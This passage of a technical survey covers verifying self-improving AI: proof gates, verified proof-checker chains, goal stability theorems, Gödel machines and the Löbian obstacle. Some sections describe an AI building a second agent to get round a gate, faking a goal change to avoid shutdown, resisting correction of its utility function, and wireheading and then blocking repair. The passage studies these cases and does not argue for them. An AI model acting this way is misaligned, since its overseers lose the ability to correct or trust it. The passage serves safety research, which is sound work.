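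The comparison with Pythagoras is also weaker for self-improvement than for ordinary engineering, because engineers can choose a program that is easy to verify, but a self-improving AI generates its own proposals, and the most useful ones may be hard to verify. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a gate, a program that must accept or refuse each proposed change. They prove that no gate that always finishes can accept every real improvement and refuse everything else. Their proof uses a proposal that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate refuses it, so either decision is wrong.

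Letting the gate make random choices does not help. If it gave the right answer to every proposal with probability at least two-thirds, an ordinary program could calculate its chance of accepting and give the more likely answer. That program would never be wrong, which is impossible. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad proposal harder to find, but the proposal still exists. But Moser and colleagues stress that only the combination of guarantees is impossible. A gate can be sound by refusing everything or complete by accepting everything.

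### A gate that requires proofs

A more useful sound gate admits a change only if the proposal comes with a formal proof that the successor meets the specification. The gate checks the proof rather than searching for one, and it always finishes because every proof it receives is finite. A refusal means only that the proposal had no valid proof, so the change may still be safe.

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes, of which 600 are safe, and it can supply proofs for 200 of the safe ones:

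| Proposed changes | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, with a proof | 200 | 0 |
| Safe, without a proof | 0 | 400 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 400 |

If the axioms are true and the checker works, no unsafe change has a valid proof, so the gate is sound. It is incomplete because it rejects two-thirds of the safe changes. Rice's theorem rules out only a gate that sorts every possible set of proposals perfectly.

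Moser and colleagues' proposal, adapted to safety, would take a forbidden action if the gate accepted it and behave safely otherwise. This gate refuses the proposal because no valid proof can show that it would be safe once admitted. The refusal makes the proposal safe, so the system loses a safe change but does not admit an unsafe one.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that such gates are not guaranteed, in general, to give the right answer for each new version. This is true of a gate that has to classify every proposal correctly, but a sound gate can refuse any proposal for which it has no proof. He also argues that a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI, so someone would have to verify the supervisor too. But a proof checker does not have to understand or predict the system it admits, so the same small program works however capable the system is.

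### What the gate costs

Refusing the 400 safe changes makes the system less capable than it could have been. Suppose, for illustration, that each safe change makes the system 1% more capable and that the gains multiply. All 600 changes would make it about 390 times as capable (1.01^600), while the 200 accepted changes would make it about seven times as capable. The real loss could be larger or smaller, depending on which changes lack proofs. Changes to a neural network's weights are especially hard to prove safe because people understand so little of what the weights do. The gate might therefore refuse many of the changes that matter most, and a developer without such a gate could advance faster.

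As theorem provers improve, they can find proofs for some safe changes that the gate would once have rejected. But the gate will always reject some safe changes. Moser and colleagues point out that a gate with a fixed proof system misses infinitely many real improvements, and it also misses infinitely many programs that never take a forbidden action. If it missed only finitely many of those programs, someone could add them by hand to the list of programs it accepts, and the completed list would solve the halting problem.

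Designers could admit more changes by accepting evidence weaker than proof. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace proof with a statistical certificate of improvement and limit the risk of error over the whole series of changes. Reducing wrong acceptances then means missing more improvements.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates this trade-off for a gate that classifies changes by a score. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. If the gate may accept, on average, only one in a million unsafe changes, it can accept only about 87 in a million safe ones. A sound gate with proofs for half of the safe changes would accept 500,000 in a million. If the centres were six standard deviations apart, the classifier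 would accept about 89% of the safe changes, but in three test systems Scrivens measured separations of less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

Scrivens also tried a sound gate on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The gate uses a limit L on how much the system's behaviour can change per unit of change in its parameters. If the current system is a distance *m* from unsafe behaviour, any change smaller than *m*/L is safe. With 147,456 adjustable parameters, the gate accepted 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones. This guarantee relied on an estimate of L, so a bad estimate could make the gate unsound. Scrivens obtained a guarantee without estimates only for up to 17,408 parameters.

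Another option is to test each change within a time limit, as many developers do. Moser and colleagues prove that if the number of proposals is also limited, a gate can find an improvement in the timed score whenever one exists. But the timed score can rise while real ability falls. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks but is too slow to finish any within the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would expose this loss.

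### If the system can rewrite the gate

The proof gate protects later versions only if each version keeps it. Suppose the specification requires only that a successor never take a forbidden action, and the system proposes a successor without the gate. A proof might show that this successor takes no forbidden action itself, without covering the versions that come after it. Without the gate, the next version could be any of the 400 unsafe ones. The specification must therefore also require every successor to keep a gate that enforces the same specification.

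Designers can prevent the system from changing the gate or allow changes under strict conditions. Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis developed for his doctoral thesis, shows that a checker can be used to verify its own replacement. It starts with a simple proof checker, A, which people can inspect. Davis used A to verify a more powerful checker, B, then B to verify C, and so on for about a dozen further steps, according to *Metamath Zero* (2019). Each new checker accepts only formulas that A would also accept, according to the project's website, Kookamara.

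A gate could replace itself in the same way. The new gate might accept shorter proofs or check them faster, so more of the 600 safe changes get through in the time available. But it could never admit a change that had no proof in the original system.

The chain also depends on its first link. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) warns that someone may be able to use a bug in a theorem prover to prove that the prover has no bugs. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Myreen and Davis therefore used a different prover, HOL4, to show that Milawa's logic is sound and that its 2,000-line core implements that logic faithfully.

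A checker can do part of this work for itself. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) corrects the common belief that nobody can verify a proof checker in its own logic. In that logic, one can prove that the checker's code follows the logic's rules, but not that the logic is consistent.

This becomes a problem if the system needs a gate with additional axioms to prove some of the 400 safe changes that the old gate refuses. The old gate may be unable to prove that the new axioms are true, and Löb's theorem creates a related difficulty even when predecessor and successor use the same axioms. People could still approve the new axioms. Moser and colleagues' theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, but that person could be wrong.

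## When an agent will keep its own goal

A proof gate can block a rewrite, but a capable system that still wants the rewrite has a reason to bypass the gate. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described an AI whose designers have made it averse to changing its own code, so it builds a second agent to run the changed code. Designers would be in a stronger position if the system did not want to change its goal. Omohundro and others argued in the 2000s that most agents with a goal will not want to change it.

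### Gandhi and the pill

Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that most utility functions would be stable in a self-modifying AI, provided that it can correctly predict the results of its changes. In their example, someone offers Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. He will probably refuse it, because he does not want to kill people. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books, to which a malicious arsonist suggests the goal of burning them.

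The argument has four premises:

1. The agent decides whether to change its goal in the same way as it decides anything else, by comparing the futures it predicts.
2. It predicts correctly that after the change it will pursue the new goal.
3. Pursuing the new goal will achieve less of the present goal than continuing to pursue the present one.
4. The agent scores the predicted futures by its present goal.

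If all four are true, the agent gives the change a lower score and refuses it. Gandhi would refuse the pill because he objects to the murders now, even though he would not mind them after taking it. Schmidhuber drew the same conclusion about his Gödel machine, which can rewrite its utility function only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function.

### When changing the goal serves the goal

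Omohundro himself gave three exceptions to the third premise. An agent might have a goal that concerns its own utility function, such as maximising how long its stored function has the value zero. It might delete part of a very large utility function to save storage, if it expects never to need that part. Or it might add a desire for revenge and show this to its enemies so that they believe its threats.

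In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the third exception. They argue that an agent may serve its old goal better by changing the goal than by changing only its behaviour, because other agents may react to the goal itself.

Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips expects to make 1,000 of them if its programmers leave it running. But they are afraid of it, and there is a 90% chance that they will switch it off before it makes any, so it expects to make 100 on average. If it rewrites its goal to care equally about paperclips and the programmers' welfare, they will leave it running and it will make 500. By its original goal, 500 is better than 100, so it makes the change. Promising to look after the programmers would not be enough, because they know that an AI with the old goal would break the promise once it was safe.

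The exception applies only if other agents can see at least part of the AI's utility function. An AI that could fake the change with little risk of discovery would serve its original goal better by faking it. An AI much more powerful than everyone around it would not need to change its goal or fake a change.

### Hibbard's Proposition 4

Hibbard turned the argument into a theorem in 2012. His agent is a program π that takes the history *h* of actions and observations so far and returns two things, an action *a* and the program π′ that will run at the next step. The value of running π after history *h* is

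*v*(π, *h*) = *u*(*h*) + γ · Σ_o ρ(*o* | *ha*) · *v*(π′, *hao*)

Here ρ(*o* | *ha*) is the probability the agent assigns to observation *o* after action *a*, *hao* is the history with that action and observation added, and γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1, for utility one step later. Let π\* be the program that always picks the action and next program with the highest value. Proposition 4 is that π\* always picks itself as the next program.

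Hibbard assumes that the discount factor never changes, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that π\* switches to another program only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history π\* switches to a different program π′. By the third assumption, running π′ must then be worth strictly more than running π\*. These values are averages over the next observation, so π′ must be worth more after at least one observation. The utility at that moment is the same for both programs, so π′ must choose a better action or next program than π\* does. This is impossible, because π\* chooses the best available pair of action and next program.

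The second assumption excludes the paperclip AI, whose programmers could read its goal. The third assumption is a weakness, because an agent often has several equally good options. Without it, the proposition shows only that *some* optimal agent never changes itself; another optimal agent might.

### Three ways to value a future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) removed that assumption in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and showed that the result depends on how the agent computes value. At each step in their model, the agent picks an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. That function determines its next policy, the rule by which it chooses actions based on the history. (In a second version, the agent picks the next policy directly.) The agent can make any modification at any time.

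At step *t* the agent has utility function *u*_t, and *h*_k is the history up to and including step *k*. Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions:

- *Hedonistic:* E_present[ Σ_{k≥t} γ^(*k*−*t*) · *u*_{k+1}(*h*_k) ]
- *Ignorant:* E_present[ Σ_{k≥t} γ^(*k*−*t*) · *u*_t(*h*_k) ]
- *Realistic:* E_actual[ Σ_{k≥t} γ^(*k*−*t*) · *u*_t(*h*_k) ]

E_present is the average over the futures the agent would expect if its present policy kept choosing every action. E_actual is the average if each action comes from whichever policy the agent has at that time. The hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have just after that step, while the other two score every step by the function they have now. Only the realistic agent accounts for how a rewrite will change its later actions.

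Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent's present utility function assigns 1 to every step in which it makes a clip. A rewrite would replace this with a function that assigns 100 to every step, whatever the agent does. The agent would then have no reason to make clips, so assume it would stop. It can still make a clip in the current step while choosing the rewrite, so the comparison starts with the next step. Counted from there, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

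| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the rewrite | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 1,000 | rewrites |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | either |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | keeps the goal |

The ignorant agent arrives at 10 for the rewrite because it assumes that it will go on making clips afterwards. (Everitt and colleagues allow only utilities from 0 to 1 per step. Dividing every figure by 100 meets this condition without affecting the choices.)

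Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem for each agent. For the hedonistic agent, a policy that always selects the utility function "1, whatever happens" has the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), so rewriting is always an optimal choice. Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a program. A bug in the program lets it type a command that resets its own utility function to 1. After that, the agent has no reason to play chess, and in the worst case its only goal is to prevent anyone from changing the function back.

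The ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two policies that take the same actions in the world and differ only in self-modification. It is therefore indifferent to changing its goal and may damage itself by accident.

The theorem for the realistic agent is the formal version of the argument about Gandhi. Let *Q*₁(*h*, *a*) be the realistic value, according to the original utility function *u*₁, of taking action *a* after history *h*. If the agent's first policy π₁ is optimal by this measure, then at every later step *t* its policy π_t satisfies

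*Q*₁(*h*, π_t(*h*)) = *Q*₁(*h*, π₁(*h*))

However the agent has modified itself, its choices therefore serve the original goal as well as the original agent's choices would have.

The proof is by induction. Suppose that the policy at step *t* makes the best choice according to *u*₁, and that this choice includes a successor that would act worse than π₁ after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so taking the same action in the world but selecting π₁ would have a higher expected value. This contradicts the assumption that the choice was best. The successor must therefore also make the best choice, and the same reasoning applies to its own successor.

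This holds no matter how the agent chooses between equally good options. It also permits useful rewrites, such as a faster program that makes the same choices, without any special penalty for self-modification. But it covers only situations the agent can reach by following its own policy, so a successor may be programmed to act badly in a situation that will never arise.

### Does rationality require a realistic agent?

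The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge the fourth premise, that the agent scores the future by its present goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that an agent can abandon its goal without ever failing to take the means to a goal it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal-preserve" button. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she stops because she no longer has the goal.

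In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows that her decision will prevent it. Another commenter expressed the disagreement in formulas. An agent can score all later outcomes by the goal it has at the start, or score each outcome by the goal it has at that time, and maximise the sum. An agent of the second kind would want to give itself very easy goals at once, as Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent does. Southan answered that the paper does not predict that AIs will change their goals, and claims only that they would not be irrational if they did.

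The critic gives the better account of Marian's decision, since a person deciding today can only use the goals she has now. For designers, how the program computes value matters more than what counts as rational. A realistic agent keeps its goal because of its value function, whether or not rationality requires it. If Southan and colleagues are right, designers cannot count on a system becoming realistic just by becoming more intelligent.

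### Agents to which the theorem does not apply

Many existing learning algorithms are not realistic agents. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists three assumptions behind the result and what violates each.

The agent must predict future scenarios with a world model and evaluate them by its present utility function. Model-free learners instead keep a record of how much reward has followed each action and favour the actions with the best record. If such a learner tried the clip rewrite and then received a reward of 100 per step, it would learn to prefer the rewrite without ever calculating how many clips it was giving up.

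The agent must also predict how a modification will affect its later actions. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action at the next step. This assumes that the agent will take the best action at that step, even if a modification has changed its policy so that it won't. A Q-learning agent is therefore like the ignorant agent in the table. Some researchers deliberately use this assumption to build agents that do not learn to resist interruption.

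Finally, the utility function must not reward a modification. If the clip agent's present function also gave a one-time bonus of 20 for rewriting itself, the realistic agent would compare 10 with 20 and accept the rewrite. Few designers would include such a bonus on purpose, but an agent that learns its utility function from data might acquire one.

The 2016 theorem also requires that the agent know which of its actions will modify it. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has changed its own policy, although none of its available actions was labelled as a rewrite. Everitt and colleagues left the study of agents that have to learn such consequences to later work.

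### Small errors of choice can grow

The theorem also assumes that the agent always finds the best action, which real programs rarely do. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies ε-optimizers, which are agents whose choices have an expected value at most ε below the best possible.

Suppose that a self-modifying agent is an ε-optimizer when it starts. Tětek and colleagues proved that at step *t*, its expected loss, compared with letting its original policy choose at that step, is at most

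min( ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ) )

To prove the bound, suppose the agent will lose δ from step *t* onwards. Discounting reduces this loss to γ^(*t*−1) · δ as seen from step 1. The agent's first choice may lose at most ε, so γ^(*t*−1) · δ ≤ ε, and dividing by γ^(*t*−1) gives the first term. The second term is the most that any agent can lose, since utility is at most 1 per step.

For γ = 0.9, the most an agent can lose is 10. If ε is 0.1, or 1% of that, the bound grows as follows:

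| Step | Largest possible expected loss from this step onwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0.29 |
| 23 | 1.0 |
| 34 | 3.2 |
| 45 | 10 (everything) |

An agent can come close to this bound. Suppose it makes clips for 44 steps and then modifies itself so that it never makes another. Discounted to the first step, the missing clips are worth 0.9^44 × 10, or about 0.097. The plan is therefore within 0.1 of the best, so an ε-optimizer may adopt it, even though at step 45 the agent loses everything it could still have achieved. An agent that cannot modify itself and is an ε-optimizer in every situation never falls more than 0.1 short of the best, measured from any step onwards.

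Greater accuracy only postpones the problem. With ε = 0.001, the bound reaches 10 at step 89 instead of step 45. Weaker discounting also slows the growth. If γ is 0.99, the most an agent can lose is 100, and an initial error of 1% of that takes 460 steps to grow to the full 100.

Errors of knowledge, by contrast, cause a loss whose limit does not rise with the number of rewrites. Tětek and colleagues proved that if an agent always finds the best action according to its own utility function and beliefs, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 when γ is 0.9. If it instead misjudges the probability of what it will observe next by up to 0.01, the limit is about 1.65 with the same γ. The agent keeps optimising the same slightly wrong *u* with the same slightly wrong beliefs, so it has no reason to accept a successor that it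 judges to be worse. They also found a limit that does not rise with the number of rewrites for an agent that discounts the future too heavily.

How much this matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If the designers care less about later steps, the loss by their own measure never exceeds ε. But they may have added the discount only because the distant future is too hard to compute, in which case they still care about what happens at step 45.

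These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that an actual agent need not do so badly. Their model also includes no people who could correct the agent. They wondered whether an agent aware of its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself, but pointed out that its reasoning about this would be subject to the same errors.

### What a verifier would have to check

The theorem shows that a realistic agent keeps its goal through each rewrite, and it covers all successors at once. The only remaining step is to prove that the first version has the right decision rule.

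Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well as measured by *u*₁, because the realistic value function is the expected utility according to *u*₁. Verification therefore means checking that a real program computes this function, and some parts of that check are much easier than others.

An inspector can check which utility function the program uses to score a predicted future. The formulas differ only in a subscript, *u*_t or *u*_{k+1}, which determines whether the rewrite in the clip example can look like a gain of 990. If the scoring code is separate from the code that chooses actions, as in the chess program, the inspector only has to read a few lines. Omohundro noted that early systems may instead have goals that are implicit in a complicated algorithm. Such an agent would have to work out what its goal is before it could tell whether a change preserves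 it.

It is harder to check that the program correctly predicts what its successors will do. The agent in the theorem can compare all policies and calculate the value of each, but a real agent may have to judge a successor that is too complex for it to simulate. Agents that require a proof before they act face a separate difficulty because of Löb's theorem.

No inspector could confirm that the program always finds the best action, and Tětek and colleagues' bound shows that starting within ε of the best is not enough. The loss stays below ε if every successor is also an ε-optimizer in every situation it reaches. But then someone has to establish this for each successor, and the theorem no longer covers all of them at once.

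Even a complete proof would establish only that the agent keeps the goal it started with. Suppose the designers of the clip agent realize they should have asked for staples and offer to correct its utility function. The agent predicts that it will make no clips after the correction, so it compares 10 with 0 and refuses, as it refused the worthless rewrite. Everitt and colleagues list such resistance as the main risk of realistic agents, and some later proposals aim to avoid it by designing goals that lead the agent to accept correction.

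For the same reason, a realistic agent meant to learn human values may delete the code that revises its utility function. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run. It could then be stuck with a false model of the world.

Yudkowsky and colleagues described this danger in the same paper that used the example of Gandhi, writing that an AI programmed with the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. But they did not favor letting an AI's values drift, since most random changes would make them worse. They tentatively suggested giving the AI a goal that refers to what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The goal itself could then stay fixed while what it required of the AI changed.

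## Proving that a successor can be trusted

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent keeps its goal because it can calculate what every possible successor would do. A real agent cannot do this for a successor more capable than itself. But it might still be able to prove something about the successor's choices without predicting them, the way an inspector can with a chess program's moves.

### The Gödel machine

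Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with two parts that run side by side. A problem solver acts in the world, perhaps quite badly, while a proof searcher looks for improvements. The searcher works from axioms about:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory
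- the program the machine starts with, including the searcher itself
- the environment, for example a set of probability distributions that might describe it
- the utility function, such as the expected sum of all rewards in the rest of the machine's life
- arithmetic, probability and logic

The machine can hold a full description of its own program because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

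The searcher tests small programs that write proofs. They can add a line to a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording the current contents of part of the memory, so they cannot write an invalid proof. Shorter programs get more time. Each program *w* has a probability P(*w*) that halves with every extra bit of length. In round *i*, the searcher runs every program for which P(*w*) is at least 2^−*i*, for up to 2^*i* · P(*w*) steps. Suppose a program ten bits long, with P(*w*) = 1/1,024, needs 1,000 steps to write the required proof. It gets enough time in round 20. By the end of that round, the searcher has spent at most about 2.1 million steps on all programs together.

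The searcher is looking for a proof that, at some time *t* in the near future,

*u*(switch to the new code at *t*) > *u*(keep the present code at *t*)

When it finds one, a short routine checks that *t* has not yet passed and hands control to the new code. The new code may then overwrite everything, including the searcher and the axioms.

Keeping the present code means continuing to search, so the right-hand side accounts for better rewrites the machine might find later. Suppose a machine with 1,000 steps left earns a reward of 1 per step. It finds a rewrite that would earn 2 per step, or 2,000 in total, but would delete the searcher. If the present searcher would need only 100 more steps to find a rewrite that earns 3 per step, waiting is worth 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800. The inequality is then false, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. Schmidhuber calls any rewrite the machine makes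 globally optimal because making it is better than waiting for any alternative.

### What the machine has to assume

Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but its conclusion requires them to be true. By Gödel's theorem, if arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent after adding the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent". A machine with false axioms could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Such errors are more likely to come from mistaken axioms about the environment than from ones about arithmetic.

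A proof must also exist, and the machine must find it in time. Schmidhuber accepted that the machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful, but he expected it to find proofs for limited rewrites more easily than for total ones. In his example, an agent has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8.30. It can prove that it should change its plans and leave now, without working out the best route. Such proofs are hard to obtain for systems that learn from noisy observations, so Wu and colleagues replaced them with statistical certificates. The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites instead of proving them useful.

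Schmidhuber also argued that later rewrites would not be destructive, because the machine makes a rewrite only after proving that it is useful for all the later rewrites it leads to. This describes what the machine must prove, but does not show that it can find a proof. Suppose a rewrite would double the speed of the searcher, so that the machine would find later rewrites sooner. To count this as a benefit, the machine has to show that those rewrites will be good, and its only basis for this is that the searcher will have proved them good. The machine therefore has to show that whatever it proves is true.

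### Agents that act only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff isolated this difficulty in a simpler model, published as a draft in June 2013. Yudkowsky introduced the draft in the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, where he called agents "tiling" if they will approve building other agents much like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats.

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives an example that fits the model. An operating system must never overwrite a certain file, but it can replace itself with a new version. Let *G* be the statement that nothing ever overwrites the file, and let *b* → *G* mean that if the system takes action *b*, then *G* is true. The system uses a theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic. It takes an action *b* only if it has found a proof of *b* → *G* in T.

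Now suppose that the system considers installing a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. Installing it is also an action, so the predecessor needs a proof in T that it secures *G*. Writing Prov(φ) for "T proves φ", the natural argument is:

1. The successor takes an action *b* only if Prov(*b* → *G*).
2. For every action *b*, if Prov(*b* → *G*), then *b* → *G*.
3. Therefore, whatever action the successor takes, *G* is true.
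4. Therefore, installing the successor secures *G*.

The predecessor can establish line 1 by reading the successor's code. Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, and line 4 follows from line 3. If the predecessor knew which action the successor would take, it could look for a proof about that action and would not need line 2. But the successor may be smarter than the predecessor and will receive inputs nobody has seen yet, so the predecessor has to cover every possible action at once.

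Line 2 means that T's proofs about actions are correct. If T could prove this line, the system's rule would permit any action. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if T proves "if Prov(φ), then φ", then T also proves φ. Let *b* be the action of filling the whole disk with zeros, and let φ be *b* → *G*. If T proves line 2, it proves "if Prov(*b* → *G*), then *b* → *G*". By Löb's theorem it then proves *b* → *G*, the statement that filling the disk with zeros will not overwrite the file. The same argument works for every other action.

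A theory that proves only true statements therefore cannot prove line 2 unless every action secures the goal. Without line 2, the system cannot use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself, a problem called the Löbian obstacle. Better theorem provers do not help, because the proof the system needs does not exist. Moser and colleagues describe work on the obstacle as a search for agents that can reason about their successors without becoming inconsistent or too conservative.

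### Why Löb's theorem is true

The proof is short. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists the four conditions it depends on:

- *Self-reference:* for any φ there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if Prov(L), then φ".
- *Necessitation:* if T proves a sentence, T also proves that it proves that sentence.
- *Distribution:* T proves that if Prov(φ → ψ) and Prov(φ), then Prov(ψ).
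- *Introspection:* T proves that if Prov(φ), then Prov(Prov(φ)).

Suppose T proves "if Prov(φ), then φ". It can then prove each of the following lines in turn:

| Line | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. If Prov(φ), then φ. | assumption |
| 2. L is equivalent to "if Prov(L), then φ". | self-reference |
| 3. If Prov(L), then T proves "if Prov(L), then φ". | line 2, necessitation, distribution |
| 4. If Prov(L), then Prov(Prov(L)). | introspection |
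| 5. If Prov(L), then Prov(φ). | lines 3 and 4, distribution |
| 6. If Prov(L), then φ. | lines 5 and 1 |
| 7. L | lines 6 and 2 |
| 8. Prov(L) | line 7, necessitation |
| 9. φ | lines 6 and 8 |

The argument never uses what φ says, which is why it applies equally to sensible actions and disastrous ones.

The logic is unlikely to contain an error, because Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, checked the surrounding theory by computer in Lean. That theory includes Robert Solovay's proof that GL, a logic whose characteristic axiom is Löb's theorem, captures all the general laws of provability that its language can express. No further law of that sort could therefore offer a way round the obstacle.

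Real agents can only search for proofs up to some length, and the theorem leaves open how long the unwanted proof would be. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how many symbols the shortest proof of φ might need, given a proof of "if Prov(φ), then φ" that is *k* symbols long. If the answer is not much more than *k*, an agent that somehow proved line 2 could soon find a proof that filling the disk with zeros is safe. If the answer is astronomically large, the agent might never find the proof, although its theory would still contain a false theorem.

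### Successors with weaker theories

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about itself, but a stronger theory can prove a weaker one correct. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same for T₁, and so on. A predecessor that uses T₅ can prove line 2 for a successor that uses T₄, so it can approve that successor.

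But each successor has a weaker theory than its predecessor, so later versions can prove less even though they should be more capable. A system that starts with T₁₀ can approve ten generations of successors in this way, and the last one, with T₀, cannot approve another. To allow a million rewrites, the system would have to start with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀.

Starting from an infinite level only postpones the problem. Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman studied series of theories that continue past all the numbered theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. A system could start with a theory that combines every numbered theory. Its first successor might then use T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, or any other numbered theory, but each later successor would have to use a lower-numbered one, as before. However high the starting level, every descending series of levels ends after finitely many steps.

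*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the obstacle by proposing a self-improving system that does not fully certify its successor and needs only approximate trust in it over a limited period.

### Agents that put everything off

Designers might try to stop the decline with an endless series of theories, each stating that the next one's proofs are correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that agents which trust their future selves without a reason tend to be consistent but unsound, meaning they prove false statements, and may put off a task forever.

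Suppose an agent's goal is that somebody presses a button at some time. It can either press the button today or leave the decision to tomorrow's successor. It reasons that the successor will act only on a proof that somebody will press the button, and that whatever the successor proves is true. It concludes that somebody will press the button even if it does nothing today, so it does nothing. The next day, the successor reasons the same way about its own successor. Nobody ever presses the button, although every agent in the series has proved that somebody will. No agent finds a contradiction, because on any given day somebody might still press the button later.

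### Counting down an unknown number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work includes a construction, parametric polymorphism, in which every successor keeps the same theory. The theory, T_κ, is arithmetic with an extra symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that the theory does not specify. For every formula φ it has the axiom:

if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

The theory proves that if it can prove a statement φ, then φ holds with κ lowered by one. Löb's theorem does not apply, because it requires the same statement φ on both sides of the implication.

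A person can see by induction that these axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they are trivially true. Suppose they are true when κ is *n*. Then everything T_κ proves about κ is true of *n*, which is what the axioms mean when κ is *n* + 1.

In the operating-system example, call a version "safe for κ updates" if it and all the versions it leads to leave the file alone through the next κ updates. The system installs a version only with a proof in T_κ that it is safe for κ updates. To approve a successor that follows the same rule, it argues as follows:

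- If κ is 0, the successor only has to leave the file alone until its next update. The system can prove this from the successor's code.
- If κ is more than 0, the successor will install only versions that T_κ proves safe for κ updates. By the new axioms, those versions are safe for κ − 1 updates. Installing one of them takes one update, so the successor is safe for κ updates.

The successor therefore meets the requirement, and it has the same theory and rule as its predecessor. Since κ could be any number, the system remains safe for any number of updates.

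This method suits goals that require something never to happen, because designers can divide them into "not in the next κ updates" for each κ. It works less well for a goal such as pressing a button eventually. If the rule requires a proof that somebody will press the button provided κ is at least 1, the predecessor can conclude from the successor's proof only that somebody will press it provided κ is at least 2. This is weaker than the rule requires, so the agent avoids endless delay but cannot leave the job to its successor. The designers have to accept the argument by induction themselves, since T_κ cannot prove its own axioms correct.

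### Weaver's four cases

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) showed that the lack of self-trust causes trouble even without a successor. For example, a machine M might be allowed to perform an action once it has proved a statement A.

M builds an assistant that uses the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M now knows Prov(A) but cannot infer A from it, so it has to check the assistant's proof line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. In another case, M has a short argument that a proof of A exists, but the proof is too long for M to write out. Designers can handle both cases by letting M act on Prov(A) as well as on A.

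That rule fails when M proves "A or Prov(A)" without proving either part. Proving either part would justify the action, but the rule doesn't let M act on the combination. The rule also fails when A is a claim about every number *n*. M may be able to prove that it can prove each case, yet be unable to prove the general statement.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some theory T could always go from proving "for every *n*, T proves A(*n*)" to proving "for every *n*, A(*n*)". Weaver proved that no consistent theory of the usual kind can. Let A(*n*) say that *n* is not the code number of a proof in T that 0 = 1. T can show that it proves every case. If *n* is not such a code number, a finite calculation proves this, and if *n* is one, T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could then conclude that A(*n*) holds for every *n*, it would prove its own consistency, which is impossible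 by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

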